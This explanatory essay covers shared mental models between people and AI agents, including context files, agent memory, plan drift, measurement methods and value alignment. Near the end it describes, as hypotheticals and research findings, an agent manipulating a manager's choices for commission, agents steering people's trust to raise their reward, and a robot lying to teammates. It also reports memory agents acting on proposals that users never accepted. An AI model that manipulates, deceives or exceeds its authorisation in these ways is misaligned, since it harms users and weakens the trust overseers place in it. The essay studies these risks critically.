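Many coding agents can write out a plan and wait for approval before they change anything. People seem to pay attention at this step, since Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than individual commands. Approving a plan establishes common ground at that point. To carry that common ground into later sessions, people keep specification files, which describe the required result, and goal files, which state the purpose of the work.

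Programmers also use context files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which an agent reads at the start of each session. These files typically describe the project, its tools and its conventions, and more than 60,000 public code repositories contain one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help. Four coding agents attempted 300 tasks from an established benchmark and 138 from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written context files. The agents worked without a context file, with one that an agent had generated, or, in the less familiar projects, with the developers' own.

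Neither kind of file made a significant difference to the share of tasks solved. Agent-written files lowered it slightly, and developers' files raised it by 2.4% on average (p = .21). Agent-written files also raised costs by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%. The agents did respond to the files, using a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for the extra cost. But overviews of the project did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

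These results are weak evidence about files that record what someone wants. For the 138 newer tasks, a language model had first turned each request into a detailed, precise specification, which left less for a context file to add. Success meant passing tests, so the results would not show whether a file helped an agent follow a developer's preferred style. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

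A smaller study with newer agents, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness. It ran Claude Code and Codex on only up to 17 tasks each, so it had a 57% chance of detecting even a difference of 30 percentage points. The near misses Khatri examined came from mistakes in design or programming, which no fact in a context file would have prevented. In one project, the context file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner, though this was an exploratory result from five tasks.

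Because agents follow these files, an outdated instruction can do harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises maintaining the files as carefully as a program's settings, and mentions one that gave three different counts of the same library's contents.

Many agents also write their own notes about a user and retrieve them in later sessions. These notes can include a plan the user never agreed to. Suppose the agent offers in February to renew expiring holds automatically, and the manager replies only about the catering. By April, its notes may list "Renew holds automatically" as her instruction.

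*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of histories in which an assistant makes the same proposal, which the user accepts in one and ignores in the other. When the proposal becomes relevant weeks later, the agent should act in the first case and ask in the second, and it scores only if it gets both right. Four lightweight models, combined with several memory systems, succeeded on at most 23% of pairs. Even with the full conversation available, the best score was 14%. The researchers also examined the memories of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. The agents had recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals in memory as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

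Their remedy combined a ledger, which records who proposed each arrangement, whether the other party accepted it and where it applies, with a check before any consequential action. With one model and memory system, this raised the score from 21% to 51% of pairs and cut unauthorised actions from 44% to 8%. Real conversations are less clear-cut than these histories. In a sample of ChatGPT logs, 24% of the assistant's proposals got no response and another 41% were accepted only implicitly.

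### How shared understanding drifts

A plan can go out of date even after both parties have accepted it. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin et al., 2026) describes how this happened in three groups whose members worked with AI agents over several months.

Researchers interviewed four members of a small scientific team that works with biological data and observed five working sessions. The team kept slides, notes, definitions and specifications in a shared repository. Before an analysis, an agent asked structured questions one at a time, and members often gathered around the screen to answer them together. In one of these "question loops", three people gave three different answers to the same question. The team could then debate the options and write the outcome into a specification before the agent wrote any code.

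The specification often left out the discussion. A colleague who took over the work received the code but not the reasons for it. This mattered because checking one analysis could require several specialists. The repository did not highlight changes, and agents did not reliably bring up earlier material when it became relevant.

The second group was a machine-learning research team, seven of whose members took part. The team relied on quarterly objectives, two-week work cycles and regular meetings. Between meetings, members sometimes believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different views of the priorities or of what would count as success. They often did not notice these differences until the next meeting. Agents made the differences worse because they produced code and analyses faster than any one member could absorb them.

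In the third case the researchers studied themselves. From March to October 2026 they worked in a repository they called the Assembly, which held their goals, specifications and documents, along with 186 meeting transcripts. Their agents consulted the goal and specification files first. But the team often didn't update these files when its reasoning changed in meetings and in conversations with agents, and the agent conversations never reached the wider repository. An agent could therefore follow the written goal and still work towards something the team no longer wanted. Similarly, if the goal in the conference's January file is "minimise total cost" and the manager decides in March that train connections matter more, an agent that reads only the file will book the business park.

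Lindley and colleagues describe the pattern as a cycle of build, act, drift and rebuild. Collaborators build enough shared understanding to take the next step. They act on it, and the action changes the situation. Their interpretations then drift apart, and at some point they have to rebuild that understanding. A file can preserve a goal through the whole cycle without recording whether the goal is still current, whether later work has replaced it, or whether everyone accepts it.

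Rebuilding takes time and many differences are harmless, so the researchers recommend it for "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a plan of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Paying the deposit and handing the conference to a colleague are two such moments. The parties don't have to agree on everything. Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026), in *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, argue on theoretical grounds that a closely aligned team may settle too early on an average solution. Three different answers to one question may therefore be worth exploring before the team picks one.

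Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that the three cases illustrate this framework but do not test it. They developed it partly from the same cases, the groups were small, and one was their own. The study included no comparable team that worked without question loops, so it cannot show whether the loops led to better science.

### What a written plan can do

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman gave a reason to doubt that a more complete plan would prevent drift. She had watched people use a photocopier whose built-in help system treated whatever they did as a step in a plan its designers had written in advance. The machine could detect only a few actions, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. When people did something the designers hadn't foreseen, it could wrongly match the action to a step in the plan and display the wrong instruction, which the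 users then tried to make sense of.

Suchman concluded that a plan is a resource for action and does not determine it. A canoeist about to run rapids may plan to keep left and then cross between two rocks. The plan helps her start in a good position, but once she is in the rapids she has to respond to the current. On this view, adding detail to a plan never removes the need to interpret it.

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that a plan doesn't have to be a fixed sequence of steps, because a program can choose each step based on new information. Modern agents routinely do this, so Suchman's argument doesn't show that machines can only follow scripts. But her argument still applies to the text of a plan, because a file written in January can't contain what the manager learns in March, however flexibly the agent reads it.

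A plan is more useful if it includes its reasons. Suppose it says "Put the registration desk at the north door, because guests will walk over from the station", and then a rail strike forces everyone to come by coach. The agent can tell that the desk should move, but without the reason it would have little basis for deciding that. If the plan also has a date and a condition for review, such as "check again if the speaker or the venue changes", its users know when to stop relying on the text. Parts that nobody can settle yet can stay open, as in a partial SharedPlan, as long as someone is responsible for filling them in.

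Limits on the agent's authority are an exception, because they have to hold even when the agent thinks the reason for them no longer applies. The manager should list them separately so that the agent doesn't interpret them as flexibly as it does the position of the registration desk.

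## Measuring shared models and their effect on team performance

The manager and the agent can read the same plan and still expect different things of each other. To find out whether they do, and whether it affects the conference, a researcher has to quantify how compatible their models are. Researchers can do this in several ways, and the apparent effect on performance depends partly on the method they choose.

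### From ratings to scores

The most thorough method starts with a task analysis that lists the important concepts. Each team member then rates how closely every pair of concepts is related. According to van Rensburg and colleagues, the scale in the flight-simulator study ran from −4, where a lot of one concept requires little of the other, to 4, where a lot of one requires a lot of the other.

A program such as Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network. In its usual form, it drops the direct link between two concepts if a chain of stronger links connects them. Researchers can then compare two members' networks to measure similarity, or a member's network with an expert's to measure accuracy.

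Suppose the manager and her deputy, a human colleague, rate six pairs of concepts from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related). An experienced event planner serves as the expert. Bold type marks the links that remain in each network.

| Pair | Manager | Deputy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and date | 2 | 1 | **7** |
| Speaker and venue | **6** | **7** | 2 |
| Speaker and catering | 1 | 2 | 1 |
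| Date and venue | **7** | **6** | **6** |
| Date and catering | **5** | **5** | 3 |
| Venue and catering | 3 | 4 | **5** |

The manager rates venue and catering at 3, for example, but her ratings also connect them through the date, with links of 7 and 5, so the direct link disappears. A simple score for two networks $A$ and $B$ divides the links they have in common by the links that appear in either:

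$$\text{score}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The manager and the deputy have the same three links, so their similarity is 3/3, or 1. Each shares only one link with the expert, out of the five that appear in either their own network or the expert's, so each has an accuracy of 1/5, or 0.2. They both think the speaker's decision depends on the venue, but the expert knows it depends on the date. They will work together smoothly, but may book a hall for a week when the speaker is abroad.

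Suppose a new deputy links the speaker to the date, the date to the venue, and the date to the catering. Her similarity to the manager and her accuracy are both 2/4, or 0.5. If she replaces the old deputy, the pair's similarity halves, but the team gains someone who will ask the speaker first. In a study that measured only similarity, this would look like a step backwards.

The choice of formula also affects the results. If we correlate the raw ratings instead of comparing networks, the original pair's similarity is .91 rather than 1, because the correlation reflects small disagreements that Pathfinder discards. With the same method, accuracy is .11 for the manager and −.22 for the old deputy.

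Van Rensburg and colleagues describe other ways to record how someone organises a task. In card sorting, people put cards describing critical incidents into piles that make sense to them. In concept mapping, they arrange a given set of concepts. In cognitive mapping, researchers take the concepts from what team members say or write. All of these methods take a lot of time, and most need a new analysis for every kind of task, which makes it hard to compare an air crew with a conference team.

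### Pausing, asking and predicting

Researchers can also freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, hide the displays and ask participants what is happening. The engineer Mica Endsley developed this method in the 1980s to study pilots. The manager and her deputy might have to say whether the hall is still on hold, when the hold lapses and whether the speaker has replied. The researchers then score their answers against the facts and against each other. This measures situation awareness, which Andrews and colleagues distinguish from a mental model. A question such as "What will the hall do if we don't pay by six?" comes closer to measuring the mental model because it requires a prediction.

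Questionnaires on perceived agreement are the quickest method. Van Rensburg and colleagues reduced the statements in earlier questionnaires to 20, and people can rate their agreement with them in a few minutes. The researcher then combines the members' ratings into a team score. The score measures whether people think they share a model, which can matter in itself. Van Rensburg and colleagues cite a study in which perceived sharing was associated with a team's viability, roughly its capacity to keep working together, while actual sharing was associated with better performance.

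Prediction is closest to the definition of a shared mental model. The experimenter stops before a decision, asks each party what the other will do next, and then lets the work continue. Suppose the manager correctly predicts nine of the agent's next ten decisions about whether to act or wait. This sounds impressive, but if the agent waited in eight of the ten cases, she could have scored eight by always saying "wait". A fairer score is the share of the possible improvement that she achieved:

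$$\frac{0.9-0.8}{1-0.8}=0.5.$$

Correct predictions can come from a false model. When the business park was full, anyone could have predicted that the agent would book the central hall, even a manager who wrongly thought it took trains into account. The test is therefore more informative if it includes cases where competing models of the agent lead to different predictions.

### How the measure changes the result

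DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's (2010) meta-analysis, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, examined whether these choices affect what researchers find. It is separate from their larger meta-analysis on team cognition and covers 23 studies of 1,511 human teams. All the studies measured how similar team members' models were, not how accurate they were. The table shows how similarity correlated with process (how members work together) and with performance, after correction for measurement error.

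| How researchers obtained the models | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of how concepts relate | .27 | .23 |
| Concept maps or card sorting | .17 | .31 |
| Questionnaires about the task | −.05 | .39 |
| Members' own accounts, coded by researchers | – | .56 |

With the questionnaires in this table, researchers ask team members about the task and compare their answers, rather than asking members whether they agree. Teams whose members gave similar answers tended to perform better, but they did not visibly work together better. Similarity predicted both outcomes when the method recorded how people connect the concepts. Similarity measured with Pathfinder networks had a correlation of .31 with both process (how well members worked together) and performance. For measures that ignored the connections, the correlations were .05 with process and .32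 with performance.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that the content of people's knowledge helps predict performance, but that only its organisation helps predict how they work together. A possible reason is that two people planning an event can agree strongly that the date and the venue matter, yet start with different ones because only one of them thinks the date determines the venue.

The evidence for this conclusion is thin, however. The Pathfinder result for process comes from three studies with 116 teams, and the .56 in the table comes from two studies with 47 teams. The questionnaire result for process averages five studies whose results varied widely, with an estimated 80% of true correlations between −.52 and .43. The measures also came from different studies, so the kind of team may explain some of the differences between them. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against detailed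 comparisons between methods and recommend using several measures on the same teams. When a single experiment finds that shared models had no effect on teamwork, the reason may be the questionnaire used to measure them.

### Measuring the AI's side

Some of these measures no longer mean the same thing when one member of the team is an AI. A program that learned to cook in *Overcooked* by trial and error cannot fill in a questionnaire, but a language model can, and it may well answer "strongly agree" to "We have the same understanding of our goals". Researchers assume that a person answers from the same knowledge she uses in her work, but they cannot safely assume this of a language model. Its answers may have little to do with the representations that affect its bookings, just as its explanation of a booking may not give the real reason. If the researcher asks in a new conversation, the agent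 may also lack the notes and messages it uses when it works.

An agent's answers can still be useful as predictions to check against its behavior. If it rates the date and the speaker as closely linked, it should wait for the speaker before it books. If it books anyway, the researcher should treat the booking as better evidence than the rating of how the agent links the two.

Researchers can also infer a mismatch from actions alone, for people as well as for AI. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo et al., 2021) describes a system that observes team members' actions, calculates how likely those actions would be under each combination of beliefs, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the members' models differ.

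The conference shows how the calculation works. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that the manager and the agent are planning for the same week in May. Someone planning for a given week does something that suits that week 80% of the time and something that suits the other week 20% of the time. The manager asks the speaker about the third week, and the agent asks the hall about the second. If they have the same week in mind, one of them has done something unusual, so the probability of this pair of actions is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. If the manager has the third week in mind and the agent the second, it is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. If they have it the other way round, it is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$. The probability that their plans differ is then

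$$\frac{0.05\times0.64+0.05\times0.04}{0.9\times0.16+0.05\times0.64+0.05\times0.04}\approx0.19.$$

After a second pair of actions like this, the probability is 47%, and after a third it is 78%. The observer could interrupt at that point, before anyone has paid a deposit.

In two simulated scenarios based on heart surgery, Seo and colleagues' method detected more than 75% of the mismatches. This figure does not include false alarms, which could be harmful in an operating theatre. The method also needs a good account of how people act given each belief. If the manager asks about both weeks out of habit, the 80% figure and everything calculated from it are wrong.

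In *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, a Georgia Institute of Technology dissertation, Walsh (2023) also inferred people's strategies from their behaviour. People decided where to place emergency supplies using six maps of a city, and the software recorded which maps they opened and for how long. From these records alone, a classifier could tell whether someone relied on a few maps or on most of them, with 92% accuracy in one city and 81% in another. The labels used to measure accuracy came from a separate statistical analysis of the same people's clicks and choices, and nobody checked them against what people said they were doing.

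### Giving people the right or the wrong model

In another experiment, Walsh gave people their models through instructions and then tested whether they had understood them. The 117 participants placed a relief resource on a grid of 100 squares, 12 times each, using four coloured maps. An AI drew a box around the area that it calculated to be best. Walsh varied three things:

- Some people had a false model of the task. They thought that purple squares were crowded areas worth 50 points, but these areas were empty after an evacuation and cost 25 points.
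- Some people also had a false model of the AI. Their instructions said that it had the same information as they did and was always right. Other people learned that it could be wrong and that it valued purple squares differently, but not who was right about them.
- One version of the AI had a false model of the person. It didn't take into account that people could not use red squares, which were hazardous, and so it recommended them.

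People who were wrong only about the task scored 12.8 points lower, out of 100, than people with correct models of both the task and the AI. People who were wrong about both scored 22.2 points lower. Each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points. The people who knew that the AI valued purple squares differently also caught up over time, presumably because they had a reason to doubt their own view when the AI avoided those squares. When the AI knew which squares people could use, they opened fewer maps. Walsh concludes that correct models on both sides improved performance, while a correct model on only one side had good and bad effects.

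This experiment gives better causal evidence than the correlations from human teams, because the experimenter chose the models. But much of the loss came from a false belief about the task, which is a failure of accuracy. The AI was a simple formula, and the only thing it modeled about the person was where she could put the resource. The experiment therefore shows that a few correct facts about a partner can help, but it provides little evidence about an agent that has to learn those facts.

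Another of Walsh's experiments tested whether an AI should adapt to how a person makes decisions. After a first session with 178 people, 90 returned and worked with one of two decision aids or with none. One aid merged four maps into one, which should suit people who like to consider only a few things. The other removed half the squares, which should suit people who prefer to weigh everything. Both aids made people faster and more accurate, but people did no better with the aid that matched their style. Merging the maps saved the most time for everyone, so modelling each person's style would have added nothing.

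Narayanan and Feigh's *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* extended this work to a person with two AI agents. One agent suggested where to put food and the other where to put a generator, and each was right half the time. Both agents also summarised two of the maps for the person, and their summaries were identical in some groups and conflicting in others. The researchers told half of the 80 participants how the agents processed the maps and where this could lead to errors.

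People who had read the explanation opened fewer maps, decided faster and accepted more of the agents' suggestions, whether or not the agents' summaries matched. But their average scores were not detectably different from those of people without the explanation when the summaries matched (p = .84), and were lower when the summaries conflicted (p < .01). Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the visible conflict made people without the explanation more careful, while those who had read it had an "illusion of understanding".

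They also point out that with conflicting agents, people who had read the explanation improved significantly over the 12 rounds, by about 1.0 point per round, while the others improved by 0.6, which was not significant. But the uncertainty on each figure is about 0.4, so the two groups may have learned equally fast. When the summaries matched, both were wrong in half of the rounds, so people could know that the agents made mistakes and still have no way to find the right answer.

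### An agent that models its partner

Unlike these experiments, which mainly varied what the person knew, *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied what the agent represented about the person. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model now long out of date. At regular intervals, one version of the agent reviewed the game so far and wrote a short description of its partner's habits, such as a preference for urgent orders, which then influenced its plans. The other version skipped this step.

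The game was a variant of *Overcooked* in which a person and the agent shared a ring-shaped kitchen and made three kinds of burger, worth 15 to 25 points each. Wrong dishes and missed orders cost 10 points. The 68 participants played three rounds with each version of the agent. Depending on the group, both sides, only one side, or neither could send messages. The table shows the average of participants' best scores.

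| Who could send messages | Agent without descriptions | Agent with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The descriptions made no significant difference to the score, but they changed how people felt about the agent. Participants did not know how the two versions differed, yet they agreed more strongly that "the agent understands me" after playing with the one that described them. The effect was fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation. A team that measured success only with a satisfaction survey would have adopted the descriptions despite the lack of a significant gain in score.

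### Why a better model may leave the score unchanged

The agent may have planned too badly to use what it had inferred about its partner. Zhang and colleagues first tested both versions with a fixed computer partner, over ten games each. The version with descriptions averaged 136 points and the other 115.5. The researchers treat this as proof that the descriptions work, but scores varied so much between games that the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance. Participants also complained that the agent ignored urgent orders and sometimes said one thing and did another.

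Stronger agents may benefit more from a model of their partner. The *Overcooked* agent that learned to anticipate its partner's moves did better with people than the agents it was compared with, but it was also trained differently from most of them, so its results don't show how much anticipation helped. A better test would be to repeat the burger experiment with a current language model and change nothing else.

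Another possibility is that the task needed little coordination. In the burger kitchen, one cook could make a whole burger alone. Each player could also see where the other was and what they were carrying, so they could often react to a partner's move without predicting it. In the coordination game between the manager and the agent, a mismatch was worth 0 and the best match 3, so a correct prediction could add up to 3. If they could each do most of the work alone and a mismatch were worth 2.5, a correct prediction could add at most 0.5. An experiment would need far more participants to detect such a small benefit. Giving each cook ingredients that the other needs would test this explanation.

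Communication can also hurt performance. People who could not exchange messages with the agent scored about 15 points higher, the value of one lettuce burger, than people who could both send and receive them. Participants said that sending messages distracted them from cooking, and most sent fewer than one per game. In the groups where the agent could write, most participants found it hard to pay attention to its messages and watched its movements instead. Each group had only 16 to 18 people, so differences in skill may explain some of the difference in scores.

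The burden of messages does not fully explain why the agent's descriptions had so little effect, because even in the group that had no messages, the version with descriptions scored only 3.6 points higher. The remaining explanations are that the agent was weak or the task undemanding, and we cannot tell from this experiment which is right. For the conference, the result is a reason to save messages for matters that an entry in the shared calendar would not make clear.

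### Whether the team beats its better member

So far the comparison has been between teams with better and worse models. A company that is deciding whether to pair the manager with an agent faces a different choice, because it could also let either of them do the work alone. A person and an AI show complementarity if together they do better than either would alone. If $T$ is the team's score, $P$ the person's and $A$ the AI's, they achieve it when

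$$T-\max(P,A)>0.$$

Suppose the manager alone gets 70 venue facts out of 100 right, the agent alone gets 80, and together they get 76. The agent has helped the manager, but the company would have had more correct facts using the agent alone.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combinations tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. A possible explanation is that people often can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. If so, when the AI is the stronger partner, most of the answers they overrule would have been right.

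Some experiments can show gains even when the average across many experiments does not. In the income experiment by Ma and colleagues, for example, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone when people answered first on cases that suited them.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, report larger gains from conversation. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. People alone were right on 55.5% of questions, GPT-4o alone on 71% and Llama alone on 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, the researchers estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16.

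Riedl and Weidmann measure these gains against people working alone, which is an easier standard than complementarity. But the teams seem to have achieved complementarity too. If we add the gains to people's average score, teams beat the better partner by very roughly 8 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong alone, teams scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by always going with the more accurate partner.

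The researchers then applied their method to data that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, from 1,621 people who received an AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. The gains came almost entirely from accepting the advice when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. This suggests one reason for the discouraging 2024 average. Someone who can only accept or reject an answer has few ways to discover what is wrong with it, whereas someone in a conversation can ask the AI to check a step. The two datasets also differed in their questions and AI systems, so the comparison does not prove that conversation made the difference.

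People who did well alone did not always do well with AI. In the main analysis, the correlation between the two abilities was only .34, although it rose to .64 among people who had answered more questions alone, which made their ability easier to measure. To explain who benefits, Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate how far each person, in their messages, took account of what the AI knew and could do, which they treat as a sign of theory of mind. In the conference example, "You can't see the building, so ask them whether there is a step at the north door" shows more of this than "Is the hall accessible?"

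People with higher ratings did better with AI, but the ratings did not reliably predict how well people did alone. On the researchers' scale, the estimated effect was 0.40 when people worked alone (95% interval −0.16 to 0.99), and working with AI added another 0.65 (95% interval 0.02 to 1.26). So the ratings may well be related to solo performance too, and the extra effect with AI is only just distinguishable from zero. A narrower version of the rating gave a larger and clearer extra effect of 1.53. Even so, the rank correlation between the ratings and the part of people's skill with AI that was unrelated to their solo ability was only .22.

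The AI's replies were also better on questions where a person took more account of its knowledge than they usually did. Stable differences between people, such as experience with chatbots, cannot explain this. Clear writing might explain it, because the theory-of-mind ratings come from the same messages that the AI answered, and a clear message gets a better answer whether or not its writer has thought about what the AI knows. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for message length, readability and spelling, but they acknowledge that their data cannot show that theory of mind caused the gains.

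The ratings also measure how much a person considered the AI's knowledge, not whether she was right about it. A manager who carefully explains the Dutch contract to an agent that reads Dutch would score highly, even though the explanation was unnecessary. An experiment could separate consideration from accuracy by teaching a randomly chosen group what a particular AI knows and does not know, and giving the others equally long advice on writing clear messages.

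## How sharing a mental model differs from value alignment

A manager may know exactly what an agent can do and what it will do next, and still be unhappy with the result. Her mental model of the agent includes its objective, but whether the agent ought to have that objective is a question of value alignment. Value alignment means making an AI's pursuit of its objectives serve what people really want or ought to want.

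### What an aligned AI should follow

Most researchers would accept that description, but they differ on the details. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that definitions varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. Some definitions concern a single user, while others concern the norms of a whole society. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, give a single-user definition, in which an AI is aligned if pursuing its stated objective also achieves what its user really wants. McKinlay and colleagues define alignment as an ongoing process in which people and AI systems express values, apply them in particular situations and balance the conflicting demands of different groups.

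Much of the disagreement is about what the AI should follow. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) lists six candidates, drawing on the work of the philosopher Iason Gabriel. The conference shows how much they can differ.

| What the agent follows | Meaning | In the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the manager tells it to do | She writes "book the cheapest venue", so it books the hotel in the business park |
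| Intentions | What she means | She meant the cheapest venue near the station, so it books the central hall |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | She has rejected three out-of-town venues, so it stops proposing them |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | She would accept the college if she knew about the trains, so it proposes the college again |
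| Interests | What is objectively best for her | She is overworked, so it picks a venue with its own catering, though she would rather choose a caterer |
| Values | What people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it | Guests who use wheelchairs must be able to get in, so it rules out venues with steps, whatever she prefers |

Shen and colleagues find a weakness in each possible goal for alignment. For instance, intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and people sometimes prefer things that hurt them. They settle on values as the goal, but acknowledge that somebody still has to decide which values count and who chooses them.

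### Five differences

The table below compares value alignment, as researchers usually understand it, with a shared mental model.

| | Shared mental model | Value alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What must match | What each party expects and what the other does | What the AI pursues and what people want or ought to want |
| In which direction | Either party can adjust to the other | The AI should adjust to people |
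| For whom | The collaborators | Everyone the AI affects |
| When | Mostly during the work | Mostly in training, before the work starts |
| What failure looks like | Surprises, duplicated work, needless checks | A bad outcome, even if nobody is surprised |

The difference in direction matters most when someone discovers a mismatch. Suppose the agent gives no weight to wheelchair access. If the manager finds out, her model of the agent becomes accurate, and she can check the venues herself. That solves the problem for the two of them, but the agent's objective hasn't changed, and the next manager who trusts it may send guests to a building they can't enter.

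The two ideas also cover different people. Shen and colleagues' account of alignment includes people who never use an AI but may be affected by it. The 200 guests are in that position, but the agent doesn't need a shared mental model with them and couldn't have one.

As for timing, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, describe the usual training method. People rate or compare answers, and from their judgements developers build a reward model $\hat r(x,y)$, which estimates how good answer $y$ is for prompt $x$. They then adjust the AI's policy $\pi_\theta$, its way of choosing answers, to solve

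$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\hat r(x,y)\bigr].$$

This formula doesn't refer to a particular manager or to what she and the agent did last week, so developers can do this work before she opens an account. Training can also give the agent a general idea of how people behave, but it can't show the manager what to expect of the agent, or the agent what to expect of her in particular.

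### Four cases

In the simplest version of alignment, an agent has only one person to satisfy, such as a manager. Their aims match if the agent's objective ranks the possible outcomes as the manager would. By this definition, the two can share aims without sharing a mental model, and vice versa.

| | Each predicts the other well | They predict each other badly |
|---|---|---|
| Same aims | The agent asks about the deposit, as she expected, and books the hall | They pay deposits on two different venues |
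| Different aims | The agent favours a hotel that pays commission, and she knows it | The agent favours that hotel, and she thinks it is looking for the lowest price |

When the manager and the agent have matching aims and matching mental models, the work goes smoothly. The manager expects the agent to ask her before any payment, so she keeps her phone on during her meeting. The agent asks something she can answer in one line because it expects a reply of that length.

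Now suppose the manager and the agent share the goal of booking the central hall, but each expects the other to be bad at deadlines. At five to six the manager phones the hall and pays a nonrefundable deposit. The agent, expecting her to forget, has just paid another nonrefundable deposit on the museum as a replacement. A better objective would not have helped, since the agent already had the same goal as the manager.

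In the third case, the agent comes from a booking company that earns commission from the hotel but not from the hall, and the agent's objective includes that commission. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, expect commercial products to have such built-in tendencies. The manager has read the terms, so she knows the hotel will be first on every list, and the agent predicts that she will scroll past it. They finish in two minutes. Their models are compatible, but the agent is not pursuing what she wants, and a colleague who hasn't read the terms may well end up in the business park.

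If neither matches, she thinks the agent is looking for the lowest price, and the agent predicts that she will like the hotel's golf course. She hates golf, and wonders why a tool for finding cheap venues keeps mentioning it. The agent's poor model of her helps her here, because its clumsy sales pitch reveals its objective.

The second and third cases are enough to show that neither achievement implies the other.

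### Prediction and manipulation

The commission-earning agent is more dangerous if the manager has not read the terms. It may then predict her well while she knows little about it. Suppose it has learned that when it lists two venues, she picks the first one 70% of the time. The hall is worth 10 to her and the hotel 4. If the agent lists them in random order, she gets 7 on average. If it uses what it knows to help her, it puts the hall first, and she gets

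$$0.7\times10+0.3\times4=8.2.$$

If it puts the hotel first to earn commission, she gets $0.7\times4+0.3\times10=5.8$. Her tendency to pick the first venue 70% of the time can raise or lower what she gets by 1.2. If she picked the first venue 90% of the time, that tendency could raise or lower it by 2.4.

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, call this problem "influential inseparability". An agent that can change someone's state of mind for the better can use the same means to change it for the worse. The problem matters to them because they want agents to influence people. In their proposal the agent's reward has two parts,

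$$R(e,p,a)=\langle r_{\text{task}}(e,a),\ r_{\text{sat}}(e,p,a)\rangle,$$

where $e$ is the state of the task, $a$ is the agent's action and $p$ is the person's internal state, including her trust, comfort and expectations. The first part rewards progress on the task and the second rewards her satisfaction. The agent can't observe $p$ directly, so it estimates it from cues such as comments or posture. If her trust seems to be falling, it might slow down and make its actions clearer.

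The agent's actions also change $p$, so it can raise its own reward by influencing the person instead of doing the task. Tsoi and colleagues reply that AI systems influence people anyway, and that designers can only limit an influence they have modelled. They suggest capping how fast an agent may change someone's trust, or adding a term that protects the person's autonomy, but have built neither. In a preliminary study, students steered a robot dog with instructions to make it look competent or incompetent. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated the robot, and their ratings correlated with the instructions at .69. A robot's behaviour can therefore change people's opinion of it in a predictable way, but the study did not test whether an agent would use this ability well.

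Satisfaction is also a risky target. Tsoi and colleagues mention that an agent might pleasantly surprise someone by exceeding her low expectations. An agent could produce the same surprise by telling the manager to expect a price of €50,000 for the hall and then announcing €45,000. She would be more satisfied but have a less accurate model of the agent. The framework also lets a designer reward accurate expectations, which would reduce this incentive.

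Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that manipulation doesn't even require different aims. A robot that knows more than its human teammate may calculate that a lie would help them both. They asked 147 people online to imagine two teammates searching a damaged building after an earthquake, and to judge three kinds of behaviour:

- One teammate falsely reports that an area is clear, so that the other will search elsewhere.
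- One explains a roundabout route by saying that a certain door is blocked. This is untrue, but the true explanation would mean listing every pile of rubble.
- One blocks the other's path to make them unlock a door that the first teammate needs to get through, which gives the other a longer route.

Some participants imagined doing this to a human teammate, some judged a robot that did it to a human, and some imagined doing it to a robot. Opinions were split, and relatively few people were in the middle. People judged the robot that misled a human almost exactly as they judged a human who did so. They were more tolerant when the robot was the victim, and about 60% then approved of the false explanation and of the blocked path. However, participants were told that the behaviour achieved its purpose or helped the team, and none of them experienced the consequences.

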